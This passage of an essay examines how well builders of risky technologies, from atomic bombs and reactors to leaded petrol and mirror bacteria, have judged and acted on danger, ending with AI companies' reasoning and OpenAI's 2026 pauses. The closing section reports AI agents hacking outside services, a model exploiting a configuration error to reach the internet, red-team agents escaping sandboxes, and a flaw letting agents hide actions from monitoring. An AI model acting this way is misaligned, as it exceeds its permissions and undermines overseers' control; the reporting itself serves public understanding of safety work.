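The same two people could therefore both be realistic or both be in denial. If the other person's false confidence instead helped the project and reduced the expected loss from 10 to 6, the dread would fall to 3, and each person would have even less reason to ignore the news.

People who ignore the danger of a technology that might kill everyone increase that danger for everyone else, so denial could spread between companies as well as within them. Bénabou also found that both realism and delusion spread from leaders to their subordinates, so a chief executive who openly discusses a risk may make it easier for employees to do the same.

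From outside, denial looks much like the race in which two companies both deploy or both wait. In private, though, competitors trapped in a race would admit that they were afraid but couldn't stop alone, and a credible agreement would solve their problem. People in denial would see little to worry about and no need for an agreement. Coxon's remark about people at OpenAI who hadn't taken in what was at stake sounds more like denial, although a sincere sceptic might give the same impression.

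### How benefits make a technology seem safer

A technology's benefits can also change how dangerous people think it is. The rule for going ahead treats benefit and risk as separate quantities. But in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), the psychologist Melissa Finucane and her colleagues argued that people often judge both from a general feeling about the technology. For example, someone who likes nuclear power will tend to think it is both useful and safe.

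They tested this in two experiments. In the first, participants rated the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, some under time pressure. People tended to give low risk ratings to things they considered beneficial, and time pressure strengthened this tendency. The researchers had expected this, because people rely more on their feelings when they have little time to think.

In the second experiment, participants read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. The text described either the risk or the benefit as high or low, and gave no information about the other. Reading that the benefit was high tended to lower people's estimates of the risk, and reading that the risk was high tended to lower their estimates of the benefit.

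In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment in two larger studies. They estimated the original effect as a strong correlation of −0.74, but with a wide margin of error, from −0.30 to −0.92. Their own studies confirmed the negative relationship, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it was riskier.

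Someone who thinks this way could count a benefit twice. Suppose an actor would lose 100 in a catastrophe and believes that the added risk is 5%. If the private benefit is 4, the actor should stop, because the expected loss is 5. But if the benefit also lowers their estimate of the risk to 3%, the expected loss seems to be 3, and they go ahead. On the incentive views, a bigger benefit makes people accept more risk without lowering their estimate of it.

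The experiments involved ordinary people and familiar technologies, and specialists who spend years studying a danger may rely less on their feelings. Evidence about AI is also mixed. In the YouGov poll mentioned earlier, people who often used AI tools were more likely than non-users to worry that AI could end humanity. If using AI makes people like it, and liking it makes it seem safe, frequent users should have worried less. They may have seen more of what the systems could do, or worried people may have had more reason to try them.

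### False alarms and corrections

Critics of this view can point out that honest, unbiased experts should overestimate dangers about as often as they underestimate them, and that society loses something each time it abandons a safe technology. Most of the mechanisms can also make people too fearful. People who consider AI extremely dangerous are the most likely to join organizations that warn about it, and they may then confirm one another's fears. The optimizer's curse also has a counterpart, because the designs that a company rejects will on average be better than it thought.

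But the two kinds of error have different consequences when anyone can act alone. If five companies decide independently about a safe and useful technology worth +1 in the earlier table, the world loses it only if all five misjudge it, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000. A harmful technology gets built if just one of them misjudges it. False alarms become the bigger problem when a single regulator or objector can stop everyone.

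People can also correct a false alarm later, but only if they keep studying the technology, because a technology that nobody uses produces no evidence of its safety. Even cautious people therefore have a reason to support small, reversible tests where possible.

Another reply is that organizations know about these biases and can take precautions. A company can assign a team to find faults, ask outsiders to check its calculations, or decide before a test which results would make it stop. The last precaution helps prevent wishful thinking, because people commit themselves before they know how they would like to interpret the evidence. It also leaves a company less free to keep looking for a design that seems safe.

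Such precautions help only if the reviewers think differently from the builders, and the reviewers may not if the company chose people whose judgment it trusts. The company also has to know how large its bias is. If it simply demanded more safety from every design, it would reject good designs along with bad ones. To set the right safety margin, it needs a record of how its past estimates compared with what happened, including estimates for projects it turned down. Companies can build such a record for ordinary faults and accidents, but for extinction they have to rely on how well people have predicted other dangers.

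## How accurate predictions about new technologies have been

Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker expect engineers to recognize a machine that could kill everyone before they switch it on, or in time to switch it off. The honest-mistake view is that they will eventually fail to recognize one. Scientists and engineers have been estimating the dangers of bombs, spacecraft and reactors for more than 80 years, so we can now compare many of their estimates with what happened.

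### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, said in a 1991 interview that J. Robert Oppenheimer had considered this "terrible possibility" by 1942. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe added that several scientists then did the calculations and found it "incredibly impossible".

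The best-known version of the calculation is a Los Alamos report from 1946, a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air loses as radiation. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed values that strongly favored ignition. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at a temperature far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce.

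They did not claim complete certainty. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that they left open a more complicated way for the reaction to spread, and called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory settled the question more firmly. They found that igniting even the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain.

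A different number, now famous, comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led another of the bomb project's laboratories. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was "slightly less".

Three in a million was therefore Compton's limit for acceptable risk, though people often repeat it as the estimated risk. Bethe denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, and wrote that ignition was "simply impossible". The 1946 report supports him in that it compares energy gains with losses and contains no probability. If Compton did use such a limit, it was less strict than it sounds. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounted to roughly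 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

The physicists were right that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere, and later work confirmed their reasons. But the outcome adds little evidence that they were good at judging such risks, because the atmosphere would almost certainly have survived even if the true risk had been one in a thousand.

Their question was also unusually easy. Physicists already understood the electrical force that keeps nuclei apart, and they needed only to show that energy losses exceeded gains, even on pessimistic assumptions. It is harder to judge how confident they were before the test than afterwards. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) says that Konopinski had already shown ignition to be impossible, and that Enrico Fermi was joking when, hours before the explosion, he took bets on the end of the world. But Edward Teller, a co-author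 of the 1946 report, wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

### A bomb twice as powerful as expected

Nine years after Trinity, the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. American scientists exploded the bomb, which used a new lithium fuel, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) gives their best guess for the yield as 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost twice the top of that range.

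Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached several inhabited islands within hours, and Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, estimate that about 665 islanders were exposed to too much radiation. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The usual explanation for the error is that the designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but overlooked that fast neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7, the other natural form of lithium. The dates make this plausible, since one of the first published papers on the lithium-7 reaction appeared on the day of the test, and by July the laboratory's estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium had risen more than sixfold.

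Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Calculations with modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where both work, showed that lithium-7 added little to the explosion. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misjudged something else, perhaps how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme heat and pressure, but think the real cause may never be fully understood.

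If they are right, experts misjudged the bomb, and many of them then misunderstood their error for decades. This is a reason to doubt that engineers will make AI safe by learning from accidents, as they did with aircraft. After a plane crash, investigators can often recover the wreckage and compare the flight with thousands of similar ones. The bomb designers had one surprising explosion, little time before the next test, and an explanation that seemed to fit.

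The laboratory could rule out igniting the atmosphere without being able to predict the size of its own bomb. To rule out ignition, the physicists could exaggerate every danger and check that it still would not happen, but to predict the yield, they had to get many quantities right at once. A builder can therefore sometimes know that a technology is safe without being able to predict what it will do, provided that the safety margin is large enough to cover the mistakes. A margin of 1.6 would not cover an error as large as the one in Bravo's predicted yield, although Konopinski and his colleagues had already allowed for a good deal of error in their assumptions.

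### When the calculation may be wrong

As in the earlier example of the physics experiment, a tiny calculated risk can be far too low if the calculation might contain a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the experts' argument is sound, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

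The experts have calculated only the chance of catastrophe if their argument is right. If they calculate a risk of one in a billion, but their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is wrong, the overall risk is just over one in a million.

Keeping those two assumptions and changing the calculated risk gives the following results:

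| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | About one in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| One in a million | About one in 500,000 | Twice as high |
| One in a thousand | One in a thousand | Almost none |
| One in ten | Just under one in ten | Almost none |

The correction therefore matters mainly when someone claims that a risk is extremely small, for example if a company claimed that its system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. When the claimed risk is 10%, a flaw in the argument is as likely to mean that the true risk is lower as higher. Most published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are a few percent or more, so the correction changes them little.

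Ord and colleagues think it is optimistic to assume that only one argument in a thousand is flawed. They cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff know that lives depend on their arithmetic, yet about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures don't measure how often experts get a catastrophic risk wrong, but they make it hard to believe that anyone's error rate is one in a billion.

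Safety arguments for particle accelerators give more direct evidence. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Reaching that figure took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

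Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. It used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they found an even lower risk, of less than one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a real danger, but the people running the collider did not know that during those five years.

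The estimates were even smaller for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10 to the power of 40. Such a figure is almost uninformative, because the chance that some assumption behind it is wrong must be vastly greater.

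Ord and colleagues calculated what it would take to keep the expected deaths from the collider below 1,000, given a world population of 6.5 billion. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument. This is the weakest part of their case, because nobody knows how likely a planet is to be destroyed when a safety argument fails, and a proof can contain an error and still reach a true conclusion.

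They also consider the objection that the same reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. With an accelerator, or a machine that might become smarter than its makers, experts at least have a mechanism to examine.

The best remedy they offer is to use several arguments that would fail for different reasons. Mangano and his co-author argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, that a stable one would probably keep an electric charge that made it easier for stars to trap, and that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If three such arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong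 only one time in a million. These arguments share some physics, so the real protection is smaller.

### Spacecraft and reactors

NASA launched the Space Shuttle 135 times, so estimates of its risk can be checked against a record of outcomes, unlike estimates for particle accelerators or atmospheric ignition. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. He remarked that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

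NASA lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The next table shows how likely that was under different estimates:

| Risk of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of losing at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About one in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |

The engineers' estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk were about right, but the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. Feynman wrote after the first accident, so hindsight may have raised some of the engineers' figures, but not enough to explain the gap between the two groups.

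Whether builders can recognize a danger depends partly on which builders one asks. At NASA, the people closest to the Shuttle hardware had a good idea of the risk, while the organization relied on a much lower estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and compares them with people who now warn about AI. The engineers' rough judgments were still accurate. But the comparison is limited, because they could inspect burnt seals and cracked turbine blades after each flight, while AI researchers have no earlier superintelligence to examine.

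Nuclear power has a longer record. In 1975 an American government study, WASH-1400, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total. At the estimated rate, about 0.7 meltdowns would be expected in that time, but five large reactors had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Counts that include partial meltdowns and early reactors are higher.

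Five reactors melted down, about seven times as many as the study predicted, but one tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima. If meltdowns were independent, the predicted rate would give only a 0.1% chance of five or more. Counting three accidents instead of five reactors raises the chance to about 4%. The study also examined only American designs, which differed greatly from the reactor at Chernobyl. American reactors had one meltdown in nearly 4,000 years of operation, and the study's rate gives about an 18% chance of at least one in that time. The American record therefore can't show that the study was wrong about the reactors it covered.

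Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque estimated the risk of nuclear meltdowns in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi Core Meltdown Changed the Probability of Nuclear Accidents* (2014). They rejected the usual statistical methods, which treat accidents as independent of one another, and used a model that gives more weight to recent years. In their model, the Fukushima accident multiplied by ten the estimated risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year. An estimate that could change so much after one accident was not very secure, even with decades of experience with hundreds of similar reactors. People will have far less experience with the first system of a new kind.

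The two records also show how experts can be wrong about a danger they have studied closely. A reactor analyst lists the ways equipment can fail, works out the probability of each, and multiplies the probabilities when an accident would require several safeguards to fail together. If three backup pumps each fail once in a hundred attempts, the calculated chance of losing all three is one in a million. But that calculation assumes the pumps fail independently, and a single flood could disable all three.

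### Alarms that turned out to be false

Castle Bravo, the Shuttle and Fukushima are famous because people underestimated a danger. When an engineer rejects a safe machine out of fear, the case rarely becomes famous, so a list of famous cases can't show how often experts underestimate danger and how often they overestimate it.

In *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms* (2013), a chapter in a collection published by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. They concluded that only four really were false alarms: the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, the warnings about the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a maize blight in the southern United States.

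They counted a case only if a government had taken precautions and later evidence showed that the precautions had been unnecessary. This excluded scares that never led to regulation and cases in which scientists were still arguing about the danger. In many of the other cases, they judged that the risk had been real.

Someone who thinks regulators are too cautious can object that this rule nearly guarantees a low count of false alarms, because evidence of safety is hard to complete and a false alarm can stay listed as an open question for decades. The critics' 88 examples were also not a random sample of warnings, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The study does show that people who complain about false alarms often choose poor examples, but it offers little evidence about whether false alarms are rare.

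The fear of igniting the atmosphere was a false alarm, and so, as far as anyone can tell, were the fears about accelerators. Hansen and Tickner's rule would exclude these cases because no government banned anything in response to them. These false alarms did very little harm, because physicists could check the danger by calculation before going ahead.

### Forecasts about AI

No one can yet check estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, but many forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to predict progress in several fields. It published the first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

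Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The tournament asked about three standard tests of AI systems and the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The typical superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the typical specialist in 2030.

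The four surprises in the same direction are not four independent mistakes, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve would have missed on all of them. The forecasters were also too optimistic about some other technologies, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Experts had had several years to notice the pattern by 2026, when the institute wrote that recent test results suggested the median expert in its current panel was still substantially underestimating AI.

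People can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how dangerous it is, since a system that solves olympiad problems earlier than expected might be harmless. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so the results do not show whether the worried or the unworried have better judgment. But the results do give less reason to hope that builders will have plenty of time. A company that plans to finish its safety work by 2035, because it expects a dangerous ability then, could be unprepared if the ability arrives in 2025, even if it was right about the danger.

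AI developers have also misjudged systems they already had. In 2026, several found that tests they believed were isolated had reached real organizations. They had full access to both the AI system and the test, and whether a test is isolated is a much simpler question than whether an AI system might one day end humanity. However, the failures were survivable and were discovered.

### Whether people find out in time

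A builder whose first prediction is wrong can still avoid disaster by discovering the mistake soon enough. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is difficult. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma.

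Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a refrigerator coolant to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were extremely safe by the usual tests. In 1973 James Lovelock and his colleagues, who had measured them in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they presented "no conceivable hazard". The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

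No one suspected that CFCs endangered the ozone layer until 1974, after about 44 years of use. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed a treaty to limit CFCs in 1987.

Molina and Rowland correctly warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but the damage was faster and more concentrated than anyone had predicted. The models that followed left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds over the poles, which release chlorine much more efficiently than reactions between gases.

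People discovered the danger to the ozone layer in time, partly through luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. The chemists' tests in 1930 would not have revealed this difference. Crutzen argued that if industry had developed similar compounds based on bromine, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

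If warnings often come late, a society might do better to adopt a powerful technology slowly. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes every industry that adopts it more productive, but it may turn out to be harmful. If it is, a disaster eventually reveals this. Some industries that have already adopted the technology then cannot stop using it, so they keep doing damage.

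Every year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should therefore be gradual, and should usually speed up over time. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, because being unable to abandon it would do more harm. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt it too early. Rules that treat all industries alike help, but generally do not fully correct this.

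The more likely a dangerous technology is to give a warning, the more a year without one should reassure people. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous. A dangerous technology would give a visible warning each year with a fixed probability, and a safe one never would.

| Yearly chance of a warning if the technology is dangerous | Belief in danger after 5 quiet years | After 10 quiet years |
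|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 13% | 8% |
| 2% | 18% | 17% |
| None | 20% | 20% |

Waiting ten years nearly settles the question in the first row, but people learn nothing from it in the last row. CFCs were close to the last row until someone thought to examine the stratosphere. People also learn less from waiting if warnings come only from using the technology. They would then learn more by using it in a few places, where the damage stays local, than by not using it at all.

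For AI, this favours reversible releases that start small, provided that the dangerous behaviour appears at small scale. A system that was harmless only because it lacked the power to do harm would pass every small test. In the model, society also survives a disaster and can learn from it. No one would be left to learn from extinction, so slow adoption has the same limit as learning from plane crashes.

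### What would settle the question, and what survivors can't know

In the evidence so far, builders judged danger well when they could use physics they understood to prove a large margin of safety, and badly when they had to predict how a complicated new system would behave. AI seems closer to the second case, because developers train their systems and then test them to find out what they can do.

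Developers could provide better evidence by writing down, before each test or release, the probability of specific, survivable failures, such as a system getting out of its test environment. Outsiders could later check how often these failures happened. If developers gave 200 events a 1% chance each, about two should occur. Ten would suggest that the true rate was nearer 5%. The record should also include abandoned projects, how long each failure went unnoticed, and whether anyone could still reverse it once it was noticed.

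Such a record could test claims of a 1% chance within a few years, but testing a claim of one in a million would take millions of predictions. People who judge small failures well also might not judge large ones well. As a partial check, Ord and colleagues suggest asking whether the theory behind an estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its estimate for the worst one.

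Humanity could only ever have observed a record in which it had not ended itself, because no one would be left to record a case in which everyone died. If 1,000 civilizations each ran an experiment with a 50% chance of destroying them, about 500 would survive, and every survivor could truthfully report that its physicists' safety predictions had never failed. Another 1,000 civilizations that ran a harmless experiment would report the same.

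Tegmark and Bostrom found a way around this bias for disasters that destroy planets. If such disasters were common, few places would last long enough for planets that formed late to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these disasters are rare. This reasoning covers natural collisions between particles, which have been happening for billions of years, but not a machine that nobody has built before. For such a machine, the only evidence free of this bias comes from accidents that left somebody alive to investigate them.

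## Whether builders stop when they learn of a danger

A warning should stop a builder who had misjudged the danger, but not one driven by private gain or rivalry. Biologists, a petrol company and the AI companies all learned of a danger in time to decide what to do about it, and they did not all decide the same way.

### Gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg to warn him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg couldn't show that this was impossible, so he postponed the experiment.

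By 1974 new methods allowed many laboratories to splice genes. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in the journal *Science*. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

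The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments and to restart most of the other work under precautions such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The precautions were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. Lawyers warned the meeting that researchers might have to pay damages if anyone fell ill, which helped persuade those who were reluctant to agree. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules.

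The biologists stopped because they suspected a danger, before anyone had fallen ill. Later work suggested that the danger was much smaller than they had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1979.

But they gave up very little. A laboratory could miss a discovery by waiting a few months, but nobody fell behind while everyone waited, and the NIH could later withhold money from anyone who broke its rules. When more was at stake, at least one team was less careful. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

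The organizers of the moratorium also intended from the start to resume gene splicing. Nobody asked them to give it up for good, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists who worked towards mirror bacteria did face that request. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have these molecules the other way round. Some scientists wanted to make one out of curiosity, and others hoped to use it to produce mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because natural enzymes can't easily break them down.

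In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, explains that immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses that limit ordinary bacteria could not infect them, so they might spread through the environment and cause deadly infections in many species. The scientists asked funders not to support creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe.

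Several of the scientists who wrote in favor of stopping research towards mirror cells had a stake in that research. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making mirror cells and gave up that goal. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making them.

Mirror bacteria are the clearest case of builders learning of a possibly catastrophic danger and stopping. The builders acted on an analysis alone, before any accident. But they, too, gave up little by stopping. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, no company was selling one, and chemists can make mirror-image drugs without one.

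Scientists agree less about research already under way. Ting Zhu, whose group in China makes large mirror-image molecules, has argued against stopping work on such molecules, although some of it could also be a step towards a mirror cell. The agreement not to build a mirror cell is too recent to have faced much pressure. It will be harder to keep if the last steps become easy and someone finds a profitable use for them.

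### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and Midgley himself had to stop work in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. Leaded petrol went on sale that February.

In October 1924 five workers died and more than 30 fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. Midgley responded by washing his hands in it and breathing its vapour in front of reporters. Several cities and states banned the fuel. In May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey owned, suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference.

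The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz describe the dispute over leaded petrol in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), named after a company representative's description of the additive. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A committee of experts then examined about 250 men and reported in January 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for more studies. The industry financed most of the research for the next four decades.

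Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926. American regulators began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The company made production safer for its workers, whose danger everyone could see. But it continued to expose the public to lead, a danger that was spread over millions of people and took years to appear. Its managers may have sincerely believed that small amounts of lead were harmless. If so, they were mistaken, but they also had a strong interest in keeping that belief, and their industry paid for the research that might have corrected it.

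A race can't explain why Ethyl kept selling its additive. The company held the patents, so no competitor could have sold the additive if Ethyl had stopped. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but anyone could make it, so Ethyl couldn't have monopolized it.

### What AI leaders believe and why they continue

Sellers of leaded petrol denied that it would harm the public, whereas several leaders of AI companies openly put the risk of disaster from their technology at about 10% to 25%. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI but no longer builds it, puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Axios adds that people inside an AI company can use a figure such as 10% simply to express great uncertainty, so it would be wrong to treat it as a measurement.

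Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he thinks most people could then die. Someone with this belief might join a company's board to prevent that outcome.

Dario Amodei's first reason for building AI is its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that if companies like his held back, authoritarian governments would control the technology.

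His most important argument about added risk is in the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He claims that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, and good practices attract talented staff. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

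If he is right, Anthropic lowers the total risk and would have reason to continue even without any private benefit. Suppose the total risk would be 20% without a company. The company's own systems add 2 percentage points, and its progress makes rivals hurry, which adds another 1. If rivals copy its safety methods and this removes 4 points, the total falls to 19%. If copying removes only 2 points, the total rises to 21%. An executive could therefore believe that AI has a 19% chance of ending in disaster and still think the company is making the world safer. The argument depends on how much rivals copy and how much they hurry, and nobody has measured either.

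Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He also says that the "race to the top", in which a company sets an example for its rivals, works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that if Anthropic could set an example from second place, its good influence is a weak reason for trying to be first.

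OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, give similar reasons. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI because it helps with science, medicine and national security. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

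### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first serious reason to stop came in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face and hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability defined as "critical" in the company's safety rules.

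OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller ones. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and says that the security work caused "great cost and delays". The hold on the largest run ended on 28 August, and the first customers received GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

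In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused the training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped.

During those days, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and the agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds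 of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The company also held back a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorized. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than two months later, on 17 November.

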